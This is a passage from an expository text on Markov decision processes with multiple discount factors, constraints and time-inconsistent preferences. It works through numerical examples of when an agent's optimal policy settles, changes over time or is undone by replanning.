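If an agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, it may never settle completely. Suppose two people share an office thermostat. One has a discount factor of 0.9 and likes 22 degrees, and the other has a discount factor of 0.5 and likes 20. They start with equal weights, and each person's discomfort is the square of the distance from their preferred temperature. The best setting is then the weighted average of 20 and 22, which changes as the weights shift. It starts at 21.0 degrees, rises to 21.3 at step 1 and 21.5 at step 2, and keeps getting closer to 22 without reaching it.

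The algorithm fails at its second step because a setting can be wrong for the patient person by an arbitrarily small amount, so there is no smallest mistake to compare with the impatient person's comfort. Carmon gives this as the reason for limiting the theorem to finite models, and the same problem can arise when there are infinitely many states. If the thermostat had only whole degrees, the best setting would be 21 for two steps and 22 from step 2 on.

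For most purposes the two thermostats behave alike. By step 10 the continuous thermostat is within a hundredth of a degree of 22, and nobody in the room could tell it was still changing. So even when the theorem fails, an agent may not keep changing in a way that matters.

### Risk aversion produces the same pattern

An agent with one goal and one discount factor can also change for a while and then settle, if it dislikes risk. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, studied agents that score a plan by

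(1/γ) × ln E[exp(γZ)]

where Z is the discounted sum of rewards and γ is now a measure of the attitude to risk. When γ is close to 0, this is roughly the average of Z plus γ/2 times its variance, so a negative γ penalises uncertainty. Discounting makes the stakes smaller at later steps, and an agent that avoids a large gamble may accept a small one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent treats a gamble at step t as if its aversion to risk were only 0.9ᵗ times as strong.

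Suppose such an agent, with γ = −1, chooses at every step between a certain reward of 0.8 and a coin toss that yields 0 or 2. The toss yields 1 on average, but at step 0 the agent values it at only about 0.57. That value rises to 0.79 by step 8 and 0.81 at step 9. The agent should therefore take the certain reward at steps 0 to 8 and toss the coin from step 9 on.

Bäuerle and colleagues proved that in every finite model some optimal policy for such an agent becomes stationary after finitely many steps. They call the earliest such step the "turnpike". They wrote a new proof of the theorem because they found parts of an older one impossible to follow and one step wrong. As with agents that have several goals, the result can fail when there are infinitely many states. An observer who sees an agent change its behaviour and then settle can't conclude that it has goals with different discount factors.

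### Discount functions for which behaviour always settles

A constant factor is only one way to discount. More generally, a discount function f gives the value f(n) of a reward of 1 at step n, as seen from the start. Carmon and Shwartz asked which discount functions still guarantee that an agent with one reward settles. They call a function exponentially representable if it is a sum of constant-factor terms,

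f(n) = c₁β₁ⁿ + c₂β₂ⁿ + c₃β₃ⁿ + …

with factors that get smaller and smaller from a largest one below 1. The sum can have infinitely many terms, and some of the coefficients can be negative, but it has to converge absolutely from some step on. An agent with such a function is formally in the same position as an agent with many goals that all reward the same things and differ only in patience.

One of their examples is

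f(n) = (exp(bⁿ) − 1) / (e − 1)

with b between 0 and 1. With b = 0.9, a reward loses about 15 per cent of its value over the first step of delay, and the loss per step then falls towards 10 per cent. This resembles human impatience, which tends to be strongest about the immediate future. In every finite MDP, an agent that discounts in this way has an optimal policy that settles.

Carmon and Shwartz proved that 2S − 1 rounds of tie-breaking are enough, even with infinitely many terms, where S is the number of states. (Their printed algorithm allows 2S + 1, but the extra rounds don't change the result.) The value of a stationary policy, as a function of the discount factor, is a ratio of two polynomials whose degrees depend on S. Two policies have the same value exactly where a polynomial of degree at most 2S − 2 is zero, and such a polynomial can't have 2S − 1 zeros unless it is zero everywhere.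 Policies still tied after 2S − 1 rounds have tied at that many different discount factors, so they tie at every discount factor, and the agent can use any of these policies. For the courier, with two states, three rounds are enough.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The discount functions that psychologists most often fit to human choices are hyperbolic, such as f(n) = 1/(1 + n), and are not exponentially representable. Carmon and Shwartz showed that every exponentially representable function eventually behaves like a single constant factor, in the sense that dividing it by β₁ⁿ gives a ratio that approaches a nonzero constant. Hyperbolic functions don't behave this way. Under 1/(1 + n), a reward loses half its value over the first step of delay, a tenth over the ninth and a hundredth over the ninety-ninth, so its value eventually exceeds what it would be under any constant factor below 1.

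The function 1/(1 + n) equals the integral of xⁿ for x from 0 to 1, so it is a blend of all the discount factors between 0 and 1. The algorithm begins with the most patient goal, but this blend has no largest discount factor and therefore no most patient goal. The function also has an infinite sum, so even a steady reward of 1 has no finite total. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that requiring a finite sum would exclude it. Hyperbolic functions that fall faster, such as 1/(1 + n)², have a finite sum but still lie outside the class. Power-law learning curves also lie outside it.

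Carmon and Shwartz proved that their bound is finite for every model only if the discount function is exponentially representable. This removes the guarantee for hyperbolic discounting, but it doesn't show that a hyperbolic agent keeps changing its behaviour. Judged from the start of deployment, the factor such an agent applies between one step and the next rises towards 1. Blackwell proved that in a finite MDP a single stationary policy is optimal for all constant factors close enough to 1, so the agent might well settle on that policy.

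### An agent that never settles

Carmon and Shwartz give an example in which the agent never settles, but it uses a different kind of discount function. The value of a reward is multiplied by 0.45 at each step, except that rewards at steps 0, 6, 12 and so on count double. The function still decreases at every step, because twice 0.45 is less than 1.

The model has five states, and the agent has a choice only in the first. It can take a short loop, which pays 3 at once and returns to the first state after two steps, or a long loop, which pays 4 at once and returns after four steps. The other states pay nothing. Three plans score as follows:

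- Always take the short loop: 6.79
- Always take the long loop: 8.17
- Alternate between the long loop and the short loop: 8.19

Under the alternating plan, the agent starts the long loop at step 0, when the loop's reward of 4 counts double, and returns to the first state at step 4. A second long loop would last until step 8 and miss the doubling at step 6, so the agent takes the short loop and returns at step 6. This pattern repeats every six steps forever.

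No optimal plan settles. Suppose one did. After settling, the agent would eventually be in the first state at a step divisible by six. The remaining problem would then be the original one with every value scaled down by the same factor, so the settled policy would have been optimal from the start. But neither deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and a random mixture of the two can't be either, since one of them would do at least as well as the mixture.

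The advantage of alternating is only 0.02, about a quarter of a per cent. The example shows that a steadily decreasing discount function does not guarantee that behaviour settles, but it depends on a calendar built into the agent's values. An employee whose results count double at the end of each quarter might have such a calendar. Goals with constant discount factors can't produce such a calendar in a finite MDP, however many goals there are.

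### Goals about the long-run average

Some goals don't discount the future at all. A highway department may care about this year's budget and about the average condition of its roads over the long run. Feinberg and Shwartz trace the combination of a discounted total with a long-run average back to a 1982 paper on managing a state's road surfaces. Krass, Filar and Sinha later developed the theory for finite models in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* (1992).

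The long-run average is the limit of the average reward per step as the number of steps grows, so nothing that happens in any finite stretch of time affects it. Liu and Filar (1995), in *Weighted Markov Decision Processes with Perturbation*, write the combined score as

λ(1 − β) × (discounted total) + (1 − λ) × (long-run average)

where λ sets the balance between the two parts and the factor 1 − β converts the discounted total to a reward per step. They report a striking result for models in which the best attainable average doesn't depend on the starting state. There the conflict between the two parts all but disappears, because an agent can get as close as it likes to the best value of both. It does what is best for the discounted total for a long time and then switches to what is best for the average. The later the switch, the less it costs the discounted total, and the average is the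 same whenever it comes.

The difficulty is that whenever the agent switches, switching later would have been better. Suppose the courier starts with a worn bicycle and has two partners, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and another who cares only about average earnings per week. The score is the sum of the two partners' values. Always riding on earns an average of 6 per week, while servicing the bicycle whenever it is worn earns 8.33.

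| Weeks of riding before the first service | Discounted total | Long-run average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.09 | 8.33 | 17.42 |
| 1 | 10.55 | 8.33 | 18.88 |
| 2 | 11.27 | 8.33 | 19.61 |
| 5 | 11.91 | 8.33 | 20.24 |
| 10 | 11.997 | 8.33 | 20.33 |
| Never serviced | 12.00 | 6.00 | 18.00 |

Each extra week of riding raises the sum a little, but riding forever lowers it to 18. The sums approach 12 + 8.33 = 20.33, but no plan reaches it, because the courier can get a discounted total of 12 only by never servicing the bicycle. So there is no optimal plan. Krass, Filar and Sinha noted this possibility, and also found that randomised stationary policies can do better than deterministic ones, and that policies that change over time can do better than both.

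The courier can still come within any chosen distance of 20.33. Riding for nine weeks is enough to come within 0.01. Liu and Filar choose a step so late that the remaining discounted rewards are smaller than the tolerance, fix the policy that is best for the average from then on, and work backwards to the start. This general method resembles the last step of Feinberg and Shwartz's algorithm. The date of the switch now depends on the tolerance, and the problem alone does not determine it. An agent that insists on a smaller loss has to wait longer. *Controlled Markov Processes on the Infinite Planning Horizon* (1993) extends the study of such mixed scores to more general sets of states and actions.

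Feinberg and Shwartz consider it more natural to replace the average with a discounted total whose factor is close to 1. This describes much the same situation but has an optimal policy. If the second partner has a factor of 0.99 and the total is again converted to earnings per week, the courier should start servicing worn bicycles at step 7. With 0.999 the switch comes at step 10, and with 0.999999 at step 20. The switching time is finite for each factor but has no upper limit as the factor approaches 1, which corresponds to the lack of an optimal policy under the average.

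No change in behaviour is needed if the first partner is patient enough. Liu and Filar show that when both parts of the score use the same rewards, every finite MDP has a threshold for the discount factor above which one stationary policy maximises both the discounted total and the average. That policy is therefore optimal however the two are weighted. For the courier the threshold is 15/22, where riding on and servicing are equally good. If the first partner's discount factor is any higher, the courier should service worn bicycles from the first week onwards.

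## Constraints with discount factors of their own

A goal can also be a limit. A delivery firm may want to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected accident costs below a fixed amount, and once the costs are below it, the firm gives up no more earnings to reduce them further. A constrained MDP describes an agent of this kind. It has the states, actions and probabilities of an ordinary MDP, one reward to maximise, and one or more costs. Each cost has a budget, an upper limit on its expected discounted total from the first step on. With one cost, the agent looks for the policy with the highest

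E[r₀ + αr₁ + α²r₂ + …]

among the policies that satisfy

E[c₀ + βc₁ + β²c₂ + …] ≤ B

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, B is the budget, and α and β are now the discount factors of the reward and the cost. Either can be larger. A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget.

### One shared discount factor

If the reward and the cost have the same discount factor, the agent still has no need to change its behaviour over time, but it may need to randomise. Suppose both factors are 0.9, the budget is 2, and the agent chooses at every step between a fast action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with no reward and no cost. Always taking the fast action would give a total discounted cost of 10, and always taking the safe action would leave the whole budget unused. Taking the fast action with probability 0.2 at each step gives an expected discounted cost of 2 and an expected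 discounted reward of 2. No feasible policy has a higher expected reward, because reward and cost are always equal in this example.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out the general proof, which works by counting discounted visits. For any policy, let

ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

where γ is the shared discount factor. This is the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, and the shares add up to 1. To get any discounted total, whether of rewards or of costs, we multiply each share by the reward or cost of that action, add up the results and divide by 1 − γ. So two policies with the same shares have the same earnings and the same costs.

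Any feasible policy, however much memory it uses, can be replaced with a stationary one that picks action a in state s with probability ν(s,a)/ν(s), where ν(s) is the original policy's total share of state s. The original shares satisfy a balance equation: the share of each state equals (1 − γ) times the chance of starting there, plus γ times the flow into it from all states. For the stationary policy, that equation has only one solution, and the original shares solve it, so the two policies have the same shares. They therefore have the same reward and cost.

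The best policy can depend on where the agent is likely to start, unlike in an ordinary MDP. The post gives an example with two positions, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent on the left can stay, which earns 0 under both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. An agent already on the right earns 1 under both. The expected second reward must not fall below zero. If the agent is sure to start on the left, it can never move. If it has a one-in-four chance of starting on the right, it can move from the left with probability up to one third, because the second reward it expects from starting on the right offsets the expected loss from moving.

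Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with M constraints and one discount factor, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. With one constraint, this policy randomises between two actions in at most one state, though it may have to do so on every visit. They also found an optimal policy that randomises only early on and is deterministic and stationary afterwards. In the example above, the agent could go fast at steps 0 and 1, go fast with probability 0.12 at step 2, and play safe from then on. That plan also costs 2 and earns 2, so the agent can change its behaviour over time but does not have to.

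Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, give conditions under which randomised stationary policies suffice even with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. If each individual state always has probability zero, the agent does not need to randomise, because it can base its choices on tiny differences between states instead.

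### Safe for fifteen steps, then fast for ever

The proof for a shared factor fails when the factors differ, because each factor has its own set of shares and one stationary policy usually can't match both. The following example is original, not from Feinberg and Shwartz. The actions and the budget of 2 are unchanged. The discount factor is still 0.9 for the cost but is now 0.99 for earnings. The best plan is as follows.

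- At steps 0 to 14, play safe.
- At step 15, go fast with probability 0.71.
- From step 16 on, always go fast.

This plan earns about 85.8. A stationary policy that goes fast with probability q uses 10q of the budget and earns 100q, so q can be at most 0.2 and the policy can earn at most 20.

The agent waits because unspent budget grows. A cost at step 1 counts only 0.9 times as much as the same cost at step 0, so an agent that spends nothing at step 0 has a budget of 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 from step 1 on, measured at step 1. The budget grows by 11 per cent with every safe step, while delaying earnings by a step reduces them by only 1 per cent. By step 15 the budget has reached 9.71. Going fast for ever from step 16 has a total cost of 10 measured at that step, or 9 measured at step 15. That leaves 0.71 for step 15 itself, so the agent goes fast at that step with probability 0.71.

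No other plan does as well. Suppose a plan sometimes goes fast at one step and sometimes plays safe at a later one. Shifting a little of the budget from the earlier step to the later one leaves total budget use unchanged and multiplies what that portion earns by 1.1 for each step of delay. For example, one fast action at step 0 uses 1 unit of budget and earns 1, while fast actions at steps 10, 11 and 12 together use 0.94 and earn 2.69. So to be optimal, the agent must play safe through step 14 and switch to going fast from step 16 on.

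The earlier proof fails here because the plan spends 20 per cent of discounted time going fast under the discount factor for cost, but 86 per cent under the one for earnings. A stationary policy with q = 0.2 matches the plan's cost but earns only 20, and one with q = 0.86 matches its earnings but costs 8.6.

A smaller budget makes the agent wait longer, but it never stops the agent from going fast in the end:

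| Budget | Fast for certain from step | Earnings of the best plan | Earnings of the best stationary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 7 | 93.6 | 50 |
| 2 | 16 | 85.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 80.3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 64.4 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 51.7 | 0.1 |

Cutting the budget to a tenth delays the fast phase by about 22 steps. Even a budget of 0.01, a thousandth of what always going fast would use, allows a fast phase that starts at step 66 and never ends. Only a budget of exactly zero keeps this agent safe for good.

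The logarithm here is the same as the one for a patient goal with a small weight, because the budget behaves much like an impatient goal with a weight of about 4.18. If we replaced the budget with a penalty of 4.18 per unit of discounted cost, going fast at step t would add 0.99ᵗ − 4.18 × 0.9ᵗ to the agent's score. This is negative before step 15, zero at step 15 and positive afterwards.

At step 15, though, the charge makes the two actions equally good, so an agent that considered only the charge could go fast then with any probability and might exceed its budget.

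With a shared discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 makes the two actions tie at every step, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play cannot be exploited.

### The general result

Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) that if a finite model has any feasible policy, it has an optimal one that is deterministic and stationary from some step on, as in the case without constraints. The objective and the constraints can each be a sum of discounted rewards with different factors. Before that step, the policy may depend on time and may randomise, but the number of extra actions it randomises over, added up over all states and steps, is at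 most the number of constraints. The plan above has this form, with one constraint and one extra action, at step 15.

Linear programming helps explain this bound intuitively. The unknowns in the example are the probabilities of going fast at each step, and both earnings and costs are weighted sums of them. If we cut the problem off at some late step, it has a best solution in which at most one probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, because there is only one budget to use up exactly. Each additional budget allows one more such probability. Feinberg and Shwartz also give a linear program that finds approximate solutions in general.

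For the case of two discount factors, *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm that computes an optimal policy, not just an approximate one. It applies to an agent that minimises one discounted cost while keeping another, with a different factor, within a limit. The fast-and-safe example fits this description if we treat the earnings that the agent forgoes by playing safe as the cost to minimise.

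The agent need not end up taking more risks. Suppose we swap the factors, so that earnings have a factor of 0.9 and costs a factor of 0.99, and set the budget at 10. Saving budget for later then makes little sense, because unspent budget grows by 1 per cent a step while delayed earnings shrink by 10 per cent. The best plan is to go fast at steps 0 to 9, go fast with probability 0.48 at step 10, and play safe from then on. It earns about 6.7, whereas the best stationary policy goes fast a tenth of the time and earns 1. In both versions, the quantity with the higher discount factor determines how the agent eventually behaves, which is earnings in the original version and costs in this one.

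With many constraints, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists can be hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Feinberg that this problem is NP-hard for models with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with a different discount factor.

There may also be no optimal plan if a requirement is not discounted at all. In an example from *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021), an agent has to reach a target eventually, and can either wait at no cost or move at a cost. If moving costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, moving after 10 steps costs 0.35 as seen from the start, and moving after 50 steps costs 0.005. Waiting longer always lowers the cost, but an agent that waits forever never reaches the target. The courier with one partner who cared only about the long-run average had the same problem.

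### Ruling out change to make planning easier

A designer can exclude plans that change over time. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, considered an agent with limited resources and several discount factors in both its objective and its constraints, and searched only among stationary deterministic policies. They restricted the search because this let them build a workable algorithm for finding such policies. They knew of no earlier algorithm that did so.

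They turned the search into a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns have to be whole numbers. Each discount factor has its own set of visit shares, and all the sets have to describe the same policy. Determinism makes this requirement easier to express. For a randomised policy, the ratios ν(s,a)/ν(s) have to agree across the sets, and a linear program can't express a condition on ratios. For a deterministic policy, every set only has to give a share of zero to the actions the agent doesn't choose, which a yes-or-no unknown for each state and action can enforce.

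Deciding whether any stationary deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard even with a single discount factor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this using a map of N cities joined by one-way roads. The agent starts in its home city and earns 1 each time it leaves home and nothing otherwise. A stationary deterministic policy always takes the same road out of each city, so if the agent ever returns home, it repeats the same loop forever. Its discounted total is 1/(1 − γᴺ) exactly when the loop has N steps, which means that it passes through every city once. Two constraints can force the total to have this value, so that a feasible policy exists only if the map allows such a tour. Deciding whether it does is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

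How much reward the agent loses under the restriction depends on the problem. In the fast-and-safe example, the only two stationary deterministic policies are always going fast and always playing safe. Always going fast breaks the budget, so the agent must always play safe and earns 0. A stationary policy that randomises earns 20, and the best plan earns 85.8. With a budget of 10 or more, the restriction doesn't reduce the reward.

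Some designers might accept a considerable loss to avoid randomised decisions, which the post points out raise questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation, for instance when a die decides what each visitor to a website sees. But those objections don't apply to an agent that switches behaviour at a fixed time. An agent that played safe through step 15 and went fast from step 16 on would never randomise, and it would still earn 85.1.

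### When the limit has to hold at every step

A budget measured only from the start lets an agent offset high costs later with low costs early. When the agent in the example begins its fast phase at step 16, its expected discounted cost from that point on is 10, five times the budget. It stays within the budget only because those costs are discounted back to step 0, where they count for less than a fifth as much.

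Whether this is a fault depends on where the cost's discount factor comes from. If the cost is a payment whose price falls by 10 per cent a step, fast actions do cost less later, and the agent is right to wait. If the cost is the risk of injuring someone, it is hard to see why an injury at step 30 should count for only 4 per cent as much as one at step 0.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. The expected discounted cost from the current state onward, calculated as if the process were starting there, must stay within that state's limit after every history the agent has some chance of reaching. In the paper's example, a robot enters a narrow passage near people. It should then keep the risk acceptable from its new position, even if the expected risk was low at deployment.

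This differs from limiting what the agent has already spent. Gan and Mandal mention earlier work on "anytime" constraints, which forbid an agent to exceed its budget at any point. Such a limit would hardly affect the safe-then-fast plan. The agent would only have to give up the coin toss at step 15, since a fast action there would bring its discounted total to 2.06.

The stricter rule can require memory even when reward and cost share one discount factor. In Gan and Mandal's example, the process starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, moves to s₃ whatever the agent does, and then ends. At s₃, action b has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while action a has a reward and cost of 0. The limit on the cost still to come is 0 at s₁ and 1 at the other two states.

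A stationary policy must use the same action probabilities every time the agent reaches s₃. Any chance of taking b there would break the limit at s₁, so the agent always takes a and earns nothing. An agent that remembers where it started can take a after s₁ and b after s₂, which earns γ/2 on average, or 0.45 with a factor of 0.9. Knowing the time step would not help, because the agent always reaches s₃ at step 1. Derman and Strauch's result, that an agent can forget how it got to its current state, doesn't apply here. Forgetting the path preserves the overall probability of each action at each step, but the new rule also limits what may follow each particular history.

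An agent may need to remember events under other kinds of constraint too. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, study tasks such as "visit region A, then region B", without discounting. In part of their example, an agent can go straight to its goal, which it can't leave, or first attempt a required visit that succeeds one time in ten. It should keep trying until it has made the visit and then go to the goal, which achieves both with certainty. No policy based only on the state and the step number can do this, because the agent can't tell from the number of steps whether an attempt has succeeded. If the state includes a record of the visit, a stationary policy is enough.

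Gan and Mandal also proved that the best stationary policy under their rule is NP-hard to find, even approximately and even if the agent may exceed each limit slightly. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄", holds. A clause is drawn at random, the agent picks one of its terms, and the term leads to a state for its variable. There the agent chooses "true" by taking an action with no cost, or "false" by taking one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A plain term such as x₁ gives its reward before the agent makes this choice, but its limit then rules out "false". A negated term gives a reward only if the agent then chooses "false". Since a stationary policy behaves the same way at a variable's state whichever clause led there, it can collect the full reward only if its choices solve the puzzle.

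An agent with memory avoids this difficulty because it can choose according to the term it came through. Gan and Mandal give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy with memory in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor, again allowing small violations of the limits. The agent stores only two numbers, the expected reward and the expected cost it still has to deliver, and updates them after every step, so it doesn't need to store its whole history.

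These theorems assume a single discount factor for reward and cost, so they don't cover the fast-and-safe example. The rule still makes sense there, and it completely changes the answer. The original plan breaks a limit of 2 after one safe step, because the remaining cost measured from step 1 is already 2.22.

To find the best plan under the rule, let Cₜ be the expected discounted cost from step t on, as seen from step t. The probability of going fast at step t is then Cₜ − 0.9Cₜ₊₁, and total earnings come to

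C₀ + 0.09 × (C₁ + 0.99C₂ + 0.99²C₃ + …)

Every term has a positive coefficient, so the agent earns most when each Cₜ takes its maximum value of 2. Its earnings are then 2 + 0.09 × 200 = 20, and its probability of going fast is 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 at every step. The same holds after every history, since a lower cost after any of them would reduce the total. The only optimal policy is therefore the stationary one, which the agent could easily improve on when the budget counted only from the start. The agent no longer changes its behaviour over time, and it earns less than a quarter of what it could earn under that earlier budget.

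The rule has no such effect when the factors are swapped. The agent that goes fast for ten steps and then acts safely starts with an expected cost of 10, which is exactly the limit. The expected cost still to come falls to 9.1 after one step and reaches zero after step 10, so the agent never exceeds the limit. Its best plan therefore stays the same, and it still has to switch from going fast to acting safely after ten steps.

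## Carrying out the first plan or planning again

So far, the agent has chosen its plan at the first step and then carried it out, even where the plan required it to act differently later. It could instead plan again along the way. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) argues that a person who is free to reconsider a plan will generally not stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected, because the plan that was best at the start is no longer best later.

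Possamaï (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, describes a committed agent as one that finds the best plan at time 0 and follows it however its incentives later change. A replanning agent works out the best plan again at every step, using its original weights as if that step were the first.

### Why a replanning agent never changes its behaviour

In the work-and-play example, both agents start with a plan to play at step 0 and work from step 1 on. The committed agent follows this plan and scores 3.20. At step 1, the replanning agent gives both goals equal weight again, so it again decides to play now and work from the next step on. It repeats this at every step, so it never works. It scores 1.00, which is the lowest of the four plans that Pitis compares and less than a third of what the agent expected at the start.

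The same reasoning applies to any MDP. An agent that replans at every step, as if that step were the first, takes the first action of the best plan from its current state. If the agent always breaks ties in the same way, this action depends only on the state and not on the step number. The agent therefore follows a stationary policy, however many goals it has and however much their discount factors differ.

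The earlier examples turn out as follows if the agent replans:

- The courier with a patient and an impatient partner, who should ride a worn bicycle for four weeks at most, never has it serviced.
- The hotel manager, who should expand after two years, puts it off every year and never expands. The total is 13.50 instead of 14.11.
- The agent with a cost budget of 2, which should play safe for fifteen steps and then go fast, plays safe for ever and earns nothing.
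- With the discount factors swapped and a budget of 10, the agent should stop going fast after about ten steps. It goes fast for ever, and its expected discounted cost is 100, ten times the limit.

In the last two cases, the agent starts every step with a fresh budget. If it kept track of how much it had used instead, it could replan as often as it liked. After one safe step, the agent with a budget of 2 would have 2.22 left, and its best plan within that budget would be the rest of the original plan.

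### Time consistency and two related properties

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties of an agent's preferences. An agent is time consistent if its ranking of two dated options stays the same as time passes. If on Monday it would rather work than play on Friday, it must still prefer work when Friday comes. Its preferences are time invariant if they depend only on how far away the options are, so that on Friday it chooses between "now" and "in a week" just as it did on Monday. They are stationary if, on any given day, delaying both options by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. (Stationary preferences are not the same as a stationary policy. The first term is about how an agent ranks options at one moment, the second about how it acts over time.)

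Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. In the work-and-play example, the agent at step 0 prefers playing now to working now, by 0.50 to 0.30. If its preferences are time invariant, it will also prefer playing to working when it reaches step 1. If it is also time consistent, it must already prefer, at step 0, to play at step 1. But at step 0 it prefers to work at step 1, by 0.27 to 0.25, so an agent with this score can't have both properties. The committed agent lacks time invariance because the relative weight of its goals shifts, and the replanning agent lacks time consistency.

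Preferences can be time consistent without being stationary. Strotz mentions a person who values champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. A day's delay matters to this person, but they need not change their mind as the date approaches. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity.

Halevy also tested the three properties on first-year economics students. They chose between a payment of 10 or 100 dollars and various amounts a week later, once with the earlier payment due immediately and once with it due in four weeks. After four weeks they chose again between an immediate payment and a later one. At least half of the students were time consistent. Only three quarters of the consistent students had stationary preferences, and so did about half of the inconsistent ones. So whether a person's preferences are stationary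 on one day poorly predicts whether they will later abandon a plan.

### Which discount functions survive replanning

Strotz considered people who discount the future based only on delay. Such a person sticks to a plan made in 1956 only if the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. The two years are one and two years away in 1956, and zero and one year away in 1957, so the discount function f must satisfy f(2)/f(1) = f(1)/f(0). The same must hold for every later pair of years, so each further year of delay must reduce the value by the same factor. A constant discount factor is therefore the only time-consistent rule based on delay alone.

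The hotel manager's rule fails this test. Alice and Bob receive the same payments, so the manager gives a payment n years away the weight (2/3)ⁿ + (1/3)ⁿ. The weight is 2 for an immediate payment, 1 after one year and about 0.56 after two. The first year of delay halves the weight and the second reduces it by only 44 per cent, although Alice and Bob each have a constant discount factor.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allowed the agent's way of discounting to change with its age. Let d(k,t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They proved that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

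d(k,t) = αₖ × d(0,t) for all t from k on

If the relative weights of the remaining dates stay the same, the agent at step k multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change. If the relative weight of any two dates changes, one can construct a choice between a reward at one date and a reward at the other that the agent will reverse.

An agent whose schedule is tied to calendar dates is time consistent, even if it values all rewards equally up to step 1,000 and ignores later ones. With two goals, the replanning agent is not time consistent, because it rescales each goal by a different constant. At step 1 it resets both weights to 1, which doubles the weight of play but raises the weight of work by only 11 per cent.

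Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent that replans at every step never gets any reward. The agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Because the agent cares only about the current step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step for the slightly larger reward, so it waits forever. Game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon, though Lattimore and Hutter note that serious problems seem rare in practice.

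They also proved that an agent loses little if it is only slightly inconsistent. Judged from the start, its loss is at most roughly the sum of all changes in its discount weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, but small changes can add up over a long time. Something similar happens when an agent has two goals. Suppose play gives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.98, and work gives 0.9 with a factor of 0.99. The best plan is to play for eleven steps and then work, which scores 90.5. An agent that replans at every step plays forever and scores 50, even though the two factors are almost equal.

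### Planning around later selves

Strotz described two options for people who foresee that they will abandon their plans. They can restrict their later choices, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. Or they can choose the best of the plans that they would actually follow.

The second approach treats the agent at each step as a separate player in a game against its later selves. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) calls this the standard approach. The game's solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies such that, after any history, no player can gain by changing its action while the others keep to their strategies.

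An example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows how foresight can help. An agent divides the value of a reward n steps away by 1 + n. It can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise on the next step for −16, and receive a benefit of 30 on the step after that. At the start, this plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A committed agent exercises anyway. A replanning agent buys the membership and goes home, which leaves it with −1. An agent that foresees this doesn't buy the membership and gets 0.

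In the work-and-play example, the agent doesn't score higher just because it can predict its own later choices. If its strategies ignore history, what it does now has no effect on what it will do later. Playing is then worth 0.5 now and working 0.3, whatever it does later. The agent therefore plays at every step and scores 1.00, the same as the replanning agent, even though it correctly expects not to work tomorrow.

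The agent can do better if its later actions depend on its earlier ones. Suppose its rule is to work as long as it has always worked, but to play for ever after a single lapse. If it works now, it can expect to keep working, which is worth 3.00. If it plays, it gets 0.5 now and another 0.5 from playing for ever afterwards, a total of 1.00, so it works. After a lapse, it would play at every later step whatever it did now, so playing now would be its best choice. The rule is therefore an equilibrium.

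| Agent | What it does | Score from step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Plays once, then works | 3.20 |
| Replanning | Plays for ever | 1.00 |
| Foresees its later choices, ignores history | Plays for ever | 1.00 |
| Foresees its later choices, plays for ever after a lapse | Works for ever | 3.00 |

Only the committed agent in this table changes its behaviour. But the threat of playing for ever can also support other patterns, such as working at every second step, or even playing once and then working, as the committed agent does. An agent that plans around its later selves may therefore change its behaviour over time, but only the committed agent has to.

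The threat may also not be credible, because after a lapse every later self would be better off if the agent forgave itself and went back to work. If the agent expects to forgive itself, it has no reason to avoid the lapse.

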